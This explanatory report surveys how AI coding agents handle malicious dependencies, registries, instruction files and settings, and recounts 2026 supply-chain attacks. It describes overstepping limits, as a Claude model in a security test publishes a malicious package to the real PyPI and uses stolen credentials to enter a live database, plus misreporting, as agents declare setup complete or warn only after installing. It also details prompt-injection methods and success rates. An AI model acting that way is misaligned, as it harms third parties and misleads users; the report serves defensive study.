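All twelve projects were written in Python and looked legitimate. Six had wrong package names, three pointed the package manager to an untrusted registry, and one specified package versions with known vulnerabilities. In another, a configuration file redirected the package manager, and in the last, an error message recommended an unrelated package.

Bagmar and Saraf ran the projects in June 2026 with nine combinations of harness and model. Claude Code used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5. GitHub's Copilot CLI used Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Codex used three OpenAI models, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, chose a model for each request. Every agent received the same short setup request, which did not mention security.

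Most projects had ten runs per pairing. Four of the name tests and the version test used ten different packages with three runs per package, which shows whether an agent recognises wrong names in general or only a famous one.

A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided the fault or flagged it before installing. For most projects, fixed rules compared the packages in the final environment with what the agent had written. For the four larger name tests, the agent failed as soon as it ran an install command with the wrong name. Nobody had registered those names, so the commands could not cause harm, but an attacker who had registered one could have run code at that point.

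The agents also gave no false warnings when setting up harmless projects, so it is unlikely that they caught faults simply by being suspicious of everything. However, there were only a few harmless projects.

### Wrong names and wrong sources

The table adds up the runs for all nine pairings.

| Where the fault was | Property it broke | Projects | Runs caught before installation |
|---|---|---|---|
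| Package name | Intended | 6 | 1,123 of 1,260 (89%) |
| Package source | Authentic | 3 | 127 of 360 (35%) |
| Package version | Safe | 1 | 0 of 270 |
| Configuration file | Authentic | 1 | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Error message | Intended | 1 | 90 of 90 |

For the projects with ten runs per pairing, all ten runs usually had the same result, so these percentages do not give each agent's chance of noticing a fault. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every fault in all 200 of its runs outside the version test. Without that pairing, the catch rate for untrusted sources falls from 35% to 27%.

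Agents caught obvious misspellings and swapped letters in a manifest in 538 of 540 runs. They caught only 451 of 540 when the name was more plausible, such as one that differs from the real name only in punctuation, or when a typo came with a reassuring explanation. More capable models did not always do better. In Claude Code, Haiku caught 46 of 60 of these names and Sonnet caught 37.

Harmful sources were harder to catch, but the paper's claim that agents miss them "almost everywhere" is too strong. Every Claude Code and Copilot pairing caught the dependency confusion project in all ten runs, while the Codex and Cursor pairings caught it in 5 of 40. Some of these catches may have been luck, since Bagmar and Saraf note that models that split this installation into separate commands did so to avoid version conflicts, not out of suspicion.

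They suggest that models do better on names because security advisories often discuss typosquats, whereas adding a second registry is routine and rarely malicious. They did not test this explanation. More simply, a model can compare a name with the popular packages it remembers, but it often cannot know which registries a company trusts.

The pattern was similar in other languages. With npm, Opus 4.8 refused to install a package from an untrusted external registry, but when the registry was on the user's own machine, Opus installed the package and warned afterwards. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed the package in both cases without a warning. All three models corrected a misspelled Rust package name, but only Opus recognised a possible attack. The other two fixed the spelling after the build failed because no package with that name existed. If an attacker had registered the misspelled name,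 that error would not have occurred.

A model that recognises someone else's wrong package name can still invent one itself. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five leading models of 2026 named packages that do not exist when writing Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. An attacker could register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and one of those packages later contained malware.

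### The same model in a different harness

Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry on the user's own machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code. To test whether the model alone explained this result, Bagmar and Saraf ran it on an identical copy of the project in Copilot CLI, where it caught the registry in 9 of 30 runs. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 9,000 comparisons.

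In its successful Claude Code runs, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected credentials. In a failed run, Sonnet reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package.

The effect reversed for an untrusted registry at an external web address, which Sonnet 4.6 caught in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. It reversed again for the project with the redirecting configuration file, which Sonnet 4.6 caught in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 0 of 10 in Copilot CLI, so neither harness was safer overall.

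It is less clear which part of the harness matters. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's success to its checkpoint before a command runs, which they think gives the model a chance to act on its doubts, and Copilot's to a system prompt that mentions security. But all the runs were non-interactive, so nobody could approve a command at the checkpoint. Switching harnesses also changes the standing instructions and the tools, so separating these causes would require changing one part of a harness at a time.

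The order in which an agent works can also affect what it notices. On the two harder groups of names, Sonnet caught 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI but only 37 of 60 in Claude Code. In Copilot CLI it tended to rewrite the manifest before installing, while in Claude Code it ran the installation line from the README. Writing out the dependencies probably made it look at each name.

### Warnings that come too late

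Bagmar and Saraf call it install-then-flag when an agent warns about a package only after installing it. In the four larger name tests, agents installed a wrong name in 91 runs and corrected or flagged it afterwards in 68 of those. If the packages had been real and malicious, their code could have run by then. A user who reads such a warning may think the agent was careful when the attacker already has the user's credentials.

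A late warning is more useful when the problem is a vulnerable version, because the user can still change the version before someone exploits it. Opus 4.8 gave a late warning in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings installed the vulnerable versions in every run and never mentioned the problem.

The package manager also affects whether the user hears about a vulnerability. In a separate experiment, Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions in each of three languages. The package managers for Python and Rust printed no security warnings, and neither model gave any. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, prints an audit report after installing. Opus relayed the warning all 20 times, but GPT-5.5 did so once.

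Surprisingly, Opus did not flag the Python packages, although it had flagged nearly all the vulnerable versions when setting up projects in Claude Code. The instruction in the second experiment named the version to install, so Opus may have assumed the user had already decided on it.

Late warnings also appeared in a test with harmful code inside the project. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, took 20 real projects, added code that would send a secret to a test server, and gave Codex with GPT-5.4 ordinary tasks in them. Over 1,920 runs, they varied the task, the wording of the user's request and whether the agent had extra rules. The secret reached the server in 24.9% of the runs in which the agent had to install and build the project, 8.6% of those in which it had to fix a bug, and 45.5% of those in which it had to run the project's tests.

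Some agents had rules against running unverified code, or against sending anything over the network without asking first. These agents raised more alerts, but often after the code had run, and Zhu and colleagues found no clear drop in successful attacks.

### Vulnerable versions in real projects

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, analysed 117,062 dependency changes made by agents and people in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for about 87% of those vulnerable agent choices.

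Agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, a net increase of 98. People's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, a net decrease of 1,316. But Singla and colleagues did not know whether agents and people were doing comparable tasks. The tasks seem to have differed, since people's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents. Many of the people may have been doing planned upgrades, which fix many vulnerabilities at once.

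It is also unclear how often agents choose dependencies at all. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used data from the same collection and found that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of pull requests. The figures from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000 additions in 33,596 pull requests. Both findings can be true only if a few pull requests added many packages or the two studies counted additions differently.

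Bagmar and Saraf say their own version test shows the mechanism behind this result, but the two situations differ. In their test, the agent installed a vulnerable version that the project's developers had already chosen, whereas in the pull requests the agent chose the version itself. An agent that always follows a project's manifest could still choose safe versions when the decision is its own.

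### Do the models lack knowledge or attention?

An agent may miss a fault because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it is busy with the task and does not apply what it knows. Bagmar and Saraf favour the second explanation, partly because the models could describe the known vulnerabilities when asked about them directly, yet installed the vulnerable versions every time.

The researchers also tested the three Codex models on a project with a hidden registry setting, varying the security instructions in the request. The models caught the setting in 0 of 15 runs with no security instruction, 5 with a general reminder to be careful, 13 when told to check names and sources, and 14 when given a specific rule about registries.

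The general reminder may have had no effect, since the same three models caught this fault at about the same rate without any security instruction (9 of 30 runs in the main experiment). The two more specific instructions made a clear difference.

None of these instructions mentioned versions, and the models installed a vulnerable version in all 60 runs of the test for that fault, though one model remarked that the version was "quite old". In another test, an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. The models evidently knew enough to act, but used that knowledge only on the kind of fault the instruction named.

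A user would therefore have to anticipate each kind of fault, which is one reason Bagmar and Saraf favour an automatic pre-install check. Similarly, *YUL* (2026) points out that telling agents to prefer the latest stable release, a common recommendation, cannot guarantee that they will.

Models also found faults when asked to review their earlier actions. In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review and whether anything looked off, Sonnet found the problem all ten times and recommended removing the package. Opus 4.8 had refused to install it.

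The review shows that Sonnet could recognise the danger, but reviewing the installation was easier than noticing the danger during setup. Sonnet had a hint from the question that something might be wrong, and the package's files were now on the machine for it to read. Bagmar and Saraf report no reviews of harmless installations, so it is unclear how often Sonnet would have raised a false alarm.

Some failures occur because the agent notices a suspicious detail but misjudges it. In Claude Code, Haiku often read the configuration file that redirected the package manager and quoted the suspicious address, but wrongly concluded that the address belonged to the company's internal systems.

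### Harmful instructions in documents

An attacker can also put harmful instructions directly in setup documents, without using a package. Kao and colleagues, whose human readers missed every planted instruction, also tested agents. Their main test used an agent that could operate a whole computer and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They edited README files from 500 real projects to include instructions to leak private data. An attack counted as successful only if the targeted file reached an outside server, and the success rate reached 85% in some conditions.

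In a simulation, four other models from 2024 and 2025 called a function that would have leaked data, which counted as a successful attack, in 46% to 79% of cases. These results cannot be compared directly with the 85%, because no data had to leave a real machine. One of the other agent programs tested found the right file and tried to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. The model had not noticed anything wrong.

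Asking a separate model whether a document was safe sometimes worked well, although Kao and colleagues conclude that model-based detectors miss most attacks. In one set of documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of the harmful files and none of the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80% of the harmful files, also without a false alarm. The other three models flagged 30% or fewer, and none of the six exceeded 30% on a harder set. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on only about ten documents.

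Newer models resist openly harmful instructions much better than older ones. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, wrote 1,070 malicious skills and tested them on eight pairings of harness and model. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the agent carried out none of the 1,070 explicit harmful instructions. When the harmful code was part of the skill's documentation, with no explicit order to run it, the agent ran it in 25 of 1,070 cases (2.3%).

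Bagmar and Saraf cite this study as a contrast between 0% and 11.6–33.5%, which exaggerates the difference. The 0% is how often the agent ran harmful code in one well-defended pairing. The higher range covers all eight pairings and includes cases in which the agent wrote the harmful code but did not run it. For the same pairing and outcome, the rates are 0% and 2.3%. That difference is still real, and an attacker who reaches thousands of users could profit from a 2.3% success rate.

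The harness affected the results here too. Sonnet 4.6 ran the harmful code in 2.3% of cases in Claude Code and 10.7% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that relied on the model alone for safety. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, ran it in 2.4% of cases in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands.

Some of the low rates are misleading because failed runs count as safe. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest combined rate of writing or running harmful code, at 11.6%, but 61% of its runs ended in a technical error. Among the runs that finished, the rate was about 30%.

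### One error message refused, another obeyed

All nine pairings in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment rejected the package that an error message recommended. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents treat an installation request in a program's output as suspicious. But in June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, published a demonstration called *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They asked Claude Code only to get a newly copied project running. It followed an error message and gave an attacker control of the machine.

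The main difference was whether the project's other files supported the message. In the experiment, the recommended package appeared in neither the README's installation instructions nor the manifest, and the project already contained the supposedly missing code. Agents mentioned both facts when explaining their refusals. In the demonstration, the agent saw an error with an instruction to complete a setup step, which the project's notes also described as necessary.

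The requests also differed. The experiment's message asked for a new package, whose name an agent can look up, while the demonstration's message asked the agent to finish setting up a package it had already installed, a step many legitimate programs require. According to eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the harmful command was not visible in the project before it ran. Reading the files could have raised suspicion but could not have shown the agent what would happen.

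The results are therefore compatible. In both cases the agent seems to have compared the error message with the rest of the project. This check works against an attacker who controls only the message, but not against one who also wrote the documentation.

Both results are less general than they look. Bagmar and Saraf used a single error message, and in many Codex runs the agent never saw it because the project's own code loaded first. Their paper seems to count those runs as catches, although the agent had nothing to refuse. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful demonstration and give no success rate, so their result shows that an agent can follow such a message but not how often one would.

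### Models released since the experiment

Anthropic's newer models resist prompt injection better than the ones Bagmar and Saraf tested. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate against the Claude models was still 0.09%, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than the checks.

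Willison called these "big claims". The test's designers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks built for the newer ones might do better. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August 2026 a security researcher, Rehberger, published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack succeeded in three of five runs, and variants succeeded in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed.

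In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and four harnesses on projects with hidden malicious code. Even commercial agents often failed, although the test included only projects that had already fooled at least one agent.

None of these results measures how often a newer model installs the wrong package because of an ordinary setup file. Better resistance to injection may not help much. Auto mode, for example, scans incoming text for attempts to take control of the agent, and a requirements file with an unfamiliar registry address contains no such attempt. Bagmar and Saraf have promised to publish most of their test projects, which would let others run the same tests on newer models.

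## How have attackers used setup steps against agents and their users?

Criminals used setup steps against real agents and their users several times in 2026. They listed false prerequisites in skills, wrote an instruction file for Codex, added commands to projects' settings and tampered with an extension that developers install to use Claude Code. Researchers also showed that machines at large companies would install packages named in faulty documentation. Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and few are counts of victims.

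| Case | Date | What it deceived | Reported reach | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills | From early 2026 | Users, through their agents | 341 malicious skills in one early count | No count of victims |
| llms.txt files (researchers' test) | August 2026 | Agents, through companies' own documentation | A few dozen installations | None, because the test code was harmless |
| Instruction file for Codex | October 2026 | The agent | One machine | None, because security software blocked it |
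| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 2026 | Tools that obey project settings | 172 packages | Hijacked packages and stolen credentials |
| Miasma | June 2026 | Tools that obey project settings | 57 packages and at least 121 repositories | Infected repositories and a maintainer locked out of an account |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | October 2026 | Cursor's marketplace and its users | At most 5,000 users | Details of affected machines sent to the attacker |

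### False prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can run commands, read files and send messages for its user, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. According to the security company Snyk (2026), in early February anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there without a security review. By then, people were submitting more than 500 skills a day, up from fewer than 50 in mid-January.

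Attackers published skills that looked useful, such as assistants for financial traders, and included a prerequisite step that installed malware when followed. On Macs, the malware was often Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects private data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that many of these skills sent the reader to a public text-sharing page for the instructions. The attackers could edit that page at any time without changing the skill, so a reviewer who approved the skill could not know what it would install later.

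It is not always clear whether the agent or the user carried out the false prerequisite. Unit 42 writes in one sentence that a later pair of skills required an action from the user, and in another that they required it from the agent. An agent with permission to run commands could act alone, while a more cautious agent might pass the instructions on to the user. The second case is ClickFix delivered by an agent, and the user may trust the request more because it comes from their own assistant. A model that declined to run the command would protect that user only if it also warned them.

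Counts of the malicious skills differ widely. The figures from Bitdefender and Koi Security, two other security companies, are as Unit 42 reports them.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | The marketplace's first few weeks | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% of those it analysed |
| Koi Security | Early February | Malicious skills | 341 |
| Snyk | 5 February | Skills that a person had confirmed as malicious | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
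| Snyk | 5 February | Skills with at least one critical problem | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | Skills with any security problem | 1,467 of 3,984 (36.8%) |
| Unit 42 | February to May | Malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked | 5 |

Most of the gap comes from definitions. Snyk's headline figure of "1467 malicious payloads" includes skills with passwords left in the text by accident and skills that read outside web pages. The 534 skills with critical problems are not all malicious either, but the 76 confirmed skills are a minimum. Snyk's scanner detected malicious code in 5.3% of ClawHub skills, which would be about 211 of the sample. Some of those may be false alarms, and others may be unconfirmed attacks.

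Dates also matter because the marketplace was growing fast. At 500 submissions a day, a week would add 3,500 skills, nearly as many as Snyk scanned. The share of malicious skills could nearly halve in a week even if nobody removed any. ClawHub was also removing malicious skills, and only 8 of the 76 Snyk found were still available when Snyk published its results.

One attacker can account for many malicious skills. Snyk traced more than 40 to one user, and it counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account. Unit 42 says that over 300 of the skills in Koi's count used the same kind of false prerequisite. The evidence therefore points to several hundred malicious skills in early February, most of them near-copies rather than separate schemes.

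ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, which runs files through many malware scanners, check published skills, and by introducing a scanner called ClawScan. These checks did not stop every malicious skill. Two of the five skills that Unit 42 found, published on 17 May, had the same false-prerequisite pattern that companies had described three months earlier. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had reported it in March. Its author had made one file so large that many scanners would skip it.

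The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One claimed to compare financial products for users in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The agent had to download a list of about 60 products before answering any question, and it then recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. A scanner looking for malicious programs could easily miss both skills, because the harm came from what the agent did with ordinary data and payments.

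OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so readers cannot tell from the five it found what share of attacks got through. Neither Unit 42 nor Snyk reports how many users were infected, and Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack.

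### Documentation that named unclaimed packages

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI models and can include installation instructions. In August 2026, news outlets reported on a study of these files by researchers at an Israeli start-up, who had scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Schneier (2026) quotes the main results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The researchers found 8,265 files, including a longer version called llms-full.txt that many sites also had. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

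The researchers then registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more contacts followed from other Fortune 500 companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

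This was a test, and there may have been no attacker behind any of the 120 files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and AI-invented text as possible causes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, contrasts this with prompt injection in a passage that a reader posted below Schneier's article. He says the instruction can be harmless when the company writes it and become dangerous later, when a stranger claims the name.

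An agent would have had trouble spotting the fault. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the wrong names that agents caught mostly resembled popular packages. In this study, the name came from the company's own website and matched a real package in the registry, so an agent would have had no better-known name to compare it with.

The study shows that the danger exists on real company machines, which tests on artificial projects cannot show. It does not measure how often agents follow such instructions, because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. The figure of 120 sites may overstate the risk, since some of the unclaimed names were web domains, not packages. Some of the contacts may also have come from security scanners, which routinely run new packages to test them. The record of which programs started the installations rules this out for those that agents started,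 but the published accounts do not give the number of those installations.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment before the story appeared. TechRadar recommends that companies correct their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as commands to run, but it doubts that agents will change soon. That change would also make agents less useful for setup.

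### An instruction file written for Codex

In October 2026, Forever Security found a file that someone had written to harm agents' users, unlike the llms.txt files, which were meant to help agents. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing an npm package already known to be malicious. The company traced the instruction to install it to a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

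*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news roundup by the anoni.net community, describes a malicious AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. AGENTS.md is an instruction file for coding agents, like CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads it when it starts. The malicious file contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an outside tool server chosen by the attacker, and then install a package. Each of these steps could appear in a genuine setup guide.

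The attack is confirmed on only one machine, where security software stopped it before any malicious code ran. npm has since removed the package. Forever Security's title states that attackers are dropping such files from the web, but nobody found out how this one arrived. The researchers showed that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, so a web page is a plausible but unproven source.

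It is also hard to tell how many people this could affect. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in a folder it does not trust, so the attack can work only on people who have already used Codex in their Downloads folder. Forever Security writes in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents at all. The second description could fit many more companies than the first, and both figures cover only Forever Security's customers.

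*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that when the researchers repeated the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator, but the researchers also ran the original file with its real package. They then wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed its settings to connect to the researchers' server, which would have let an attacker capture the user's login token. Nobody has reported finding a Claude Code file of this kind on a real user's machine.

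These rates are far higher than those in the general injection tests of newer models, where attacks on Codex succeeded about 6% of the time. The way the text reached the model probably explains much of the difference. In most injection tests, the hostile text is in content the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, and models learn to treat orders found there as suspect. An instruction file reaches the model as guidance the user has supposedly approved, so malicious requests in it can succeed without looking like an attempt to take control.

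A harness could refuse to treat the Downloads folder as trusted, or ask the user about a newly added instruction file. Forever Security therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. Neither company had publicly responded by 2 November.

### Settings that run commands

A project can include settings files with setup commands that the editor or harness runs directly, without involving the model. The security company Tenable notes that developers use these commands to prepare an environment, load credentials or check tool versions at the start of an agent session.

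Some of these files take effect when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests, and others when the developer opens the folder or starts an agent in it. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists seven tools that read such files, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editors VS Code and Cursor. In most cases, the tool first asks once whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep, which sells software to block malicious packages, says that developers click through this question without reading it. It gives no measurement, though this would fit how people treat other permission prompts. Someone who wants to read a project's code may also not realise from the question that agreeing lets the project run commands.

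Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the 2025 worm, used such files to stay on machines and to spread. According to VentureBeat, it began on 11 May 2026 by publishing, within six minutes, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Within 48 hours, it had reached 403 versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI. *Mini Shai Hulud*, a guide from the security company Expel, lists packages from Mistral AI and OpenSearch among those affected and links the worm to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The worm took over the automated jobs that projects use to publish their releases, so the malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance, a verifiable record of where a package was built and from what source.

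After stealing credentials, the worm added start-up commands to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code. Uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove these commands, because the settings are stored outside npm's package folder, so the worm runs again the next time someone opens the project. Victims of credential theft usually revoke the stolen credentials, but the worm would erase their home folder if they did so before isolating the machine, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz that VentureBeat cites.

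The worm also copied the settings files into other projects. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, reports that the worm went through every repository the victim's GitHub account could reach and wrote a file into up to 50 branches (parallel versions) of each. A developer could therefore run the worm by opening a colleague's project, without installing an infected package. An earlier campaign had already put similar VS Code files into more than 1,900 public repositories. Mini Shai-Hulud added the command that runs when Claude Code starts.

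Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in early June. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes two parallel campaigns. One published 57 malicious npm packages in at least 286 versions. The other added the worm directly to projects on GitHub, without using a package registry.

In one such project, mantine-datatable, the attacker presented the change as a routine dependency update, but it changed no dependencies. It added a large credential-stealing program, named to look like a setup script. It also added five small files, each of which made a different tool run the program: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or npm's test command. Settings files for two more package managers appeared in other repositories. A developer who reviewed only the project's list of packages would have seen no change.

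SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories, which took longer to clean up than to find. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a second search on 11 June found the program in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. That search covered both the old list and newly discovered cases, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show how much the outbreak had grown. Nearly all of the repositories that owners had cleaned belonged to organisations with a security team, such as Microsoft. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* says that GitHub automatically disabled 73 repositories, 49 of them connected with Microsoft, in under two minutes. If that is right, GitHub acted very quickly on some repositories while many others stayed infected for over a week.

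The harm to project owners is well established. At least one maintainer lost access to their GitHub account for several days, and the attackers must already have had working credentials for the infected repositories, because adding files requires them. The harm from the settings files themselves is less certain. The attackers could have stolen those credentials through the npm packages, and none of these reports includes a count of developers who ran the worm by opening a project. According to SafeDep's overview, most of the four editors and agents ask for trust first, so its statement that opening an infected project in one of them runs the program "with no further interaction" is accurate only for developers who had already trusted the folder or whose tool did not ask.

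A better model would therefore do little to stop the start-up commands in either worm. Protection has to come from the question about trust, the person who reviews changes to the project, or limits on what the commands can reach.

### A tampered copy of the Claude Code extension

Attackers can exploit the installation of the agent itself. On 29 October 2026, tampered, malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which connects Claude Code to the editor, were available in Cursor's own extension marketplace for about 11 hours.

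The attack began with a leaked access key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says the key belonged to Fireworks, a company that Cursor used to train and run AI models. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' sessions, a few of which contained users' credentials. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential there that gave access to the marketplace. The attacker then placed the tampered copies directly in the marketplace's file store for downloads.

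Cursor later reported that Anthropic had not published the malicious copies and that the public collection of extensions that supplies Cursor's marketplace never contained them. This rules out early reports that the malicious version had come from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace, a claim that *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* attributes to a security company's chief technology officer. Even so, users saw the copy under Anthropic's name in the place where they normally got the extension. Cursor also updates extensions automatically by default, so some users may have received it without doing anything.

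The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Cursor's *Security notice* says it sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of environment variables, but not their values, which often include passwords and keys. It also tried to give the attacker lasting login access to the machine. This failed on most computers because it needed administrator rights, and the code also contained errors. The code still added the attacker's login key and programs that kept trying to connect, and uninstalling the extension did not necessarily remove these.

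Cursor, whose systems the attacker had entered, says that at most 5,000 users received the tampered extension, based on downloads during those 11 hours. Neither Cursor nor the security researchers who examined the code have reported a case in which the attacker logged in to a user's machine.

Cursor says that before the extension appeared, its monitoring had detected the intruder and it had started replacing credentials. It removed the extension, closed the marketplace while it checked the other extensions, and had the hosting company take the attacker's server offline. The first version of its security notice named only release 2.1.313. Cursor added 2.1.312 a day later, so users with that release who read only the first version could have wrongly concluded that their machines were safe.

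## Has an agent itself used a setup step to do harm?

People were behind all of these attacks, even when a worm or an agent carried them out. But in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, started an attack itself. It published a malicious package under a name it had found in a company's setup instructions, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

The model's task in a security test was to break into a fictional company, and it repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. It identified a prerequisite as a way onto other people's machines, because they would install the package without checking it. It was not hiding sabotage from its user.

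### A package that did not exist

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt did not limit where the model could look.

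Mythos 5 found the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which required a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it automatically. The llms.txt files that pointed to unregistered names had the same weakness, but in that case researchers claimed the names as a harmless test.

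In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls this a supply-chain attack that "the model invented on its own". That may give the model too much credit, because Anthropic later wrote that exploiting the missing package was plausibly the test's intended solution. But the test's designers are very unlikely to have intended an upload to the real PyPI.

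The model chose its plan within its first 70 actions and published the package at around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to gain the ability to publish. Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. Anthropic now believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies doing this kind of scanning. These scanners routinely install new packages, and the setup instructions existed only inside the test, so the installations are not evidence that developers would follow a false prerequisite.

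Anthropic says PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, found from PyPI's records that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes. A genuine package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day, and Hakan calculates that if 1% of those users had installed the malicious one, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. Nothing supports the 1% figure, which is probably far too high. By comparison, Tschacher's 200 typosquats reached an average of about 86 internet addresses each over two months.

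### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic found the incident in a review of 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The review found two other cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. In July, Anthropic judged all three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models' mistake was understandable because Anthropic had told them there was no internet access and such tests often include realistic details.

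The July report already contained evidence against this view. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

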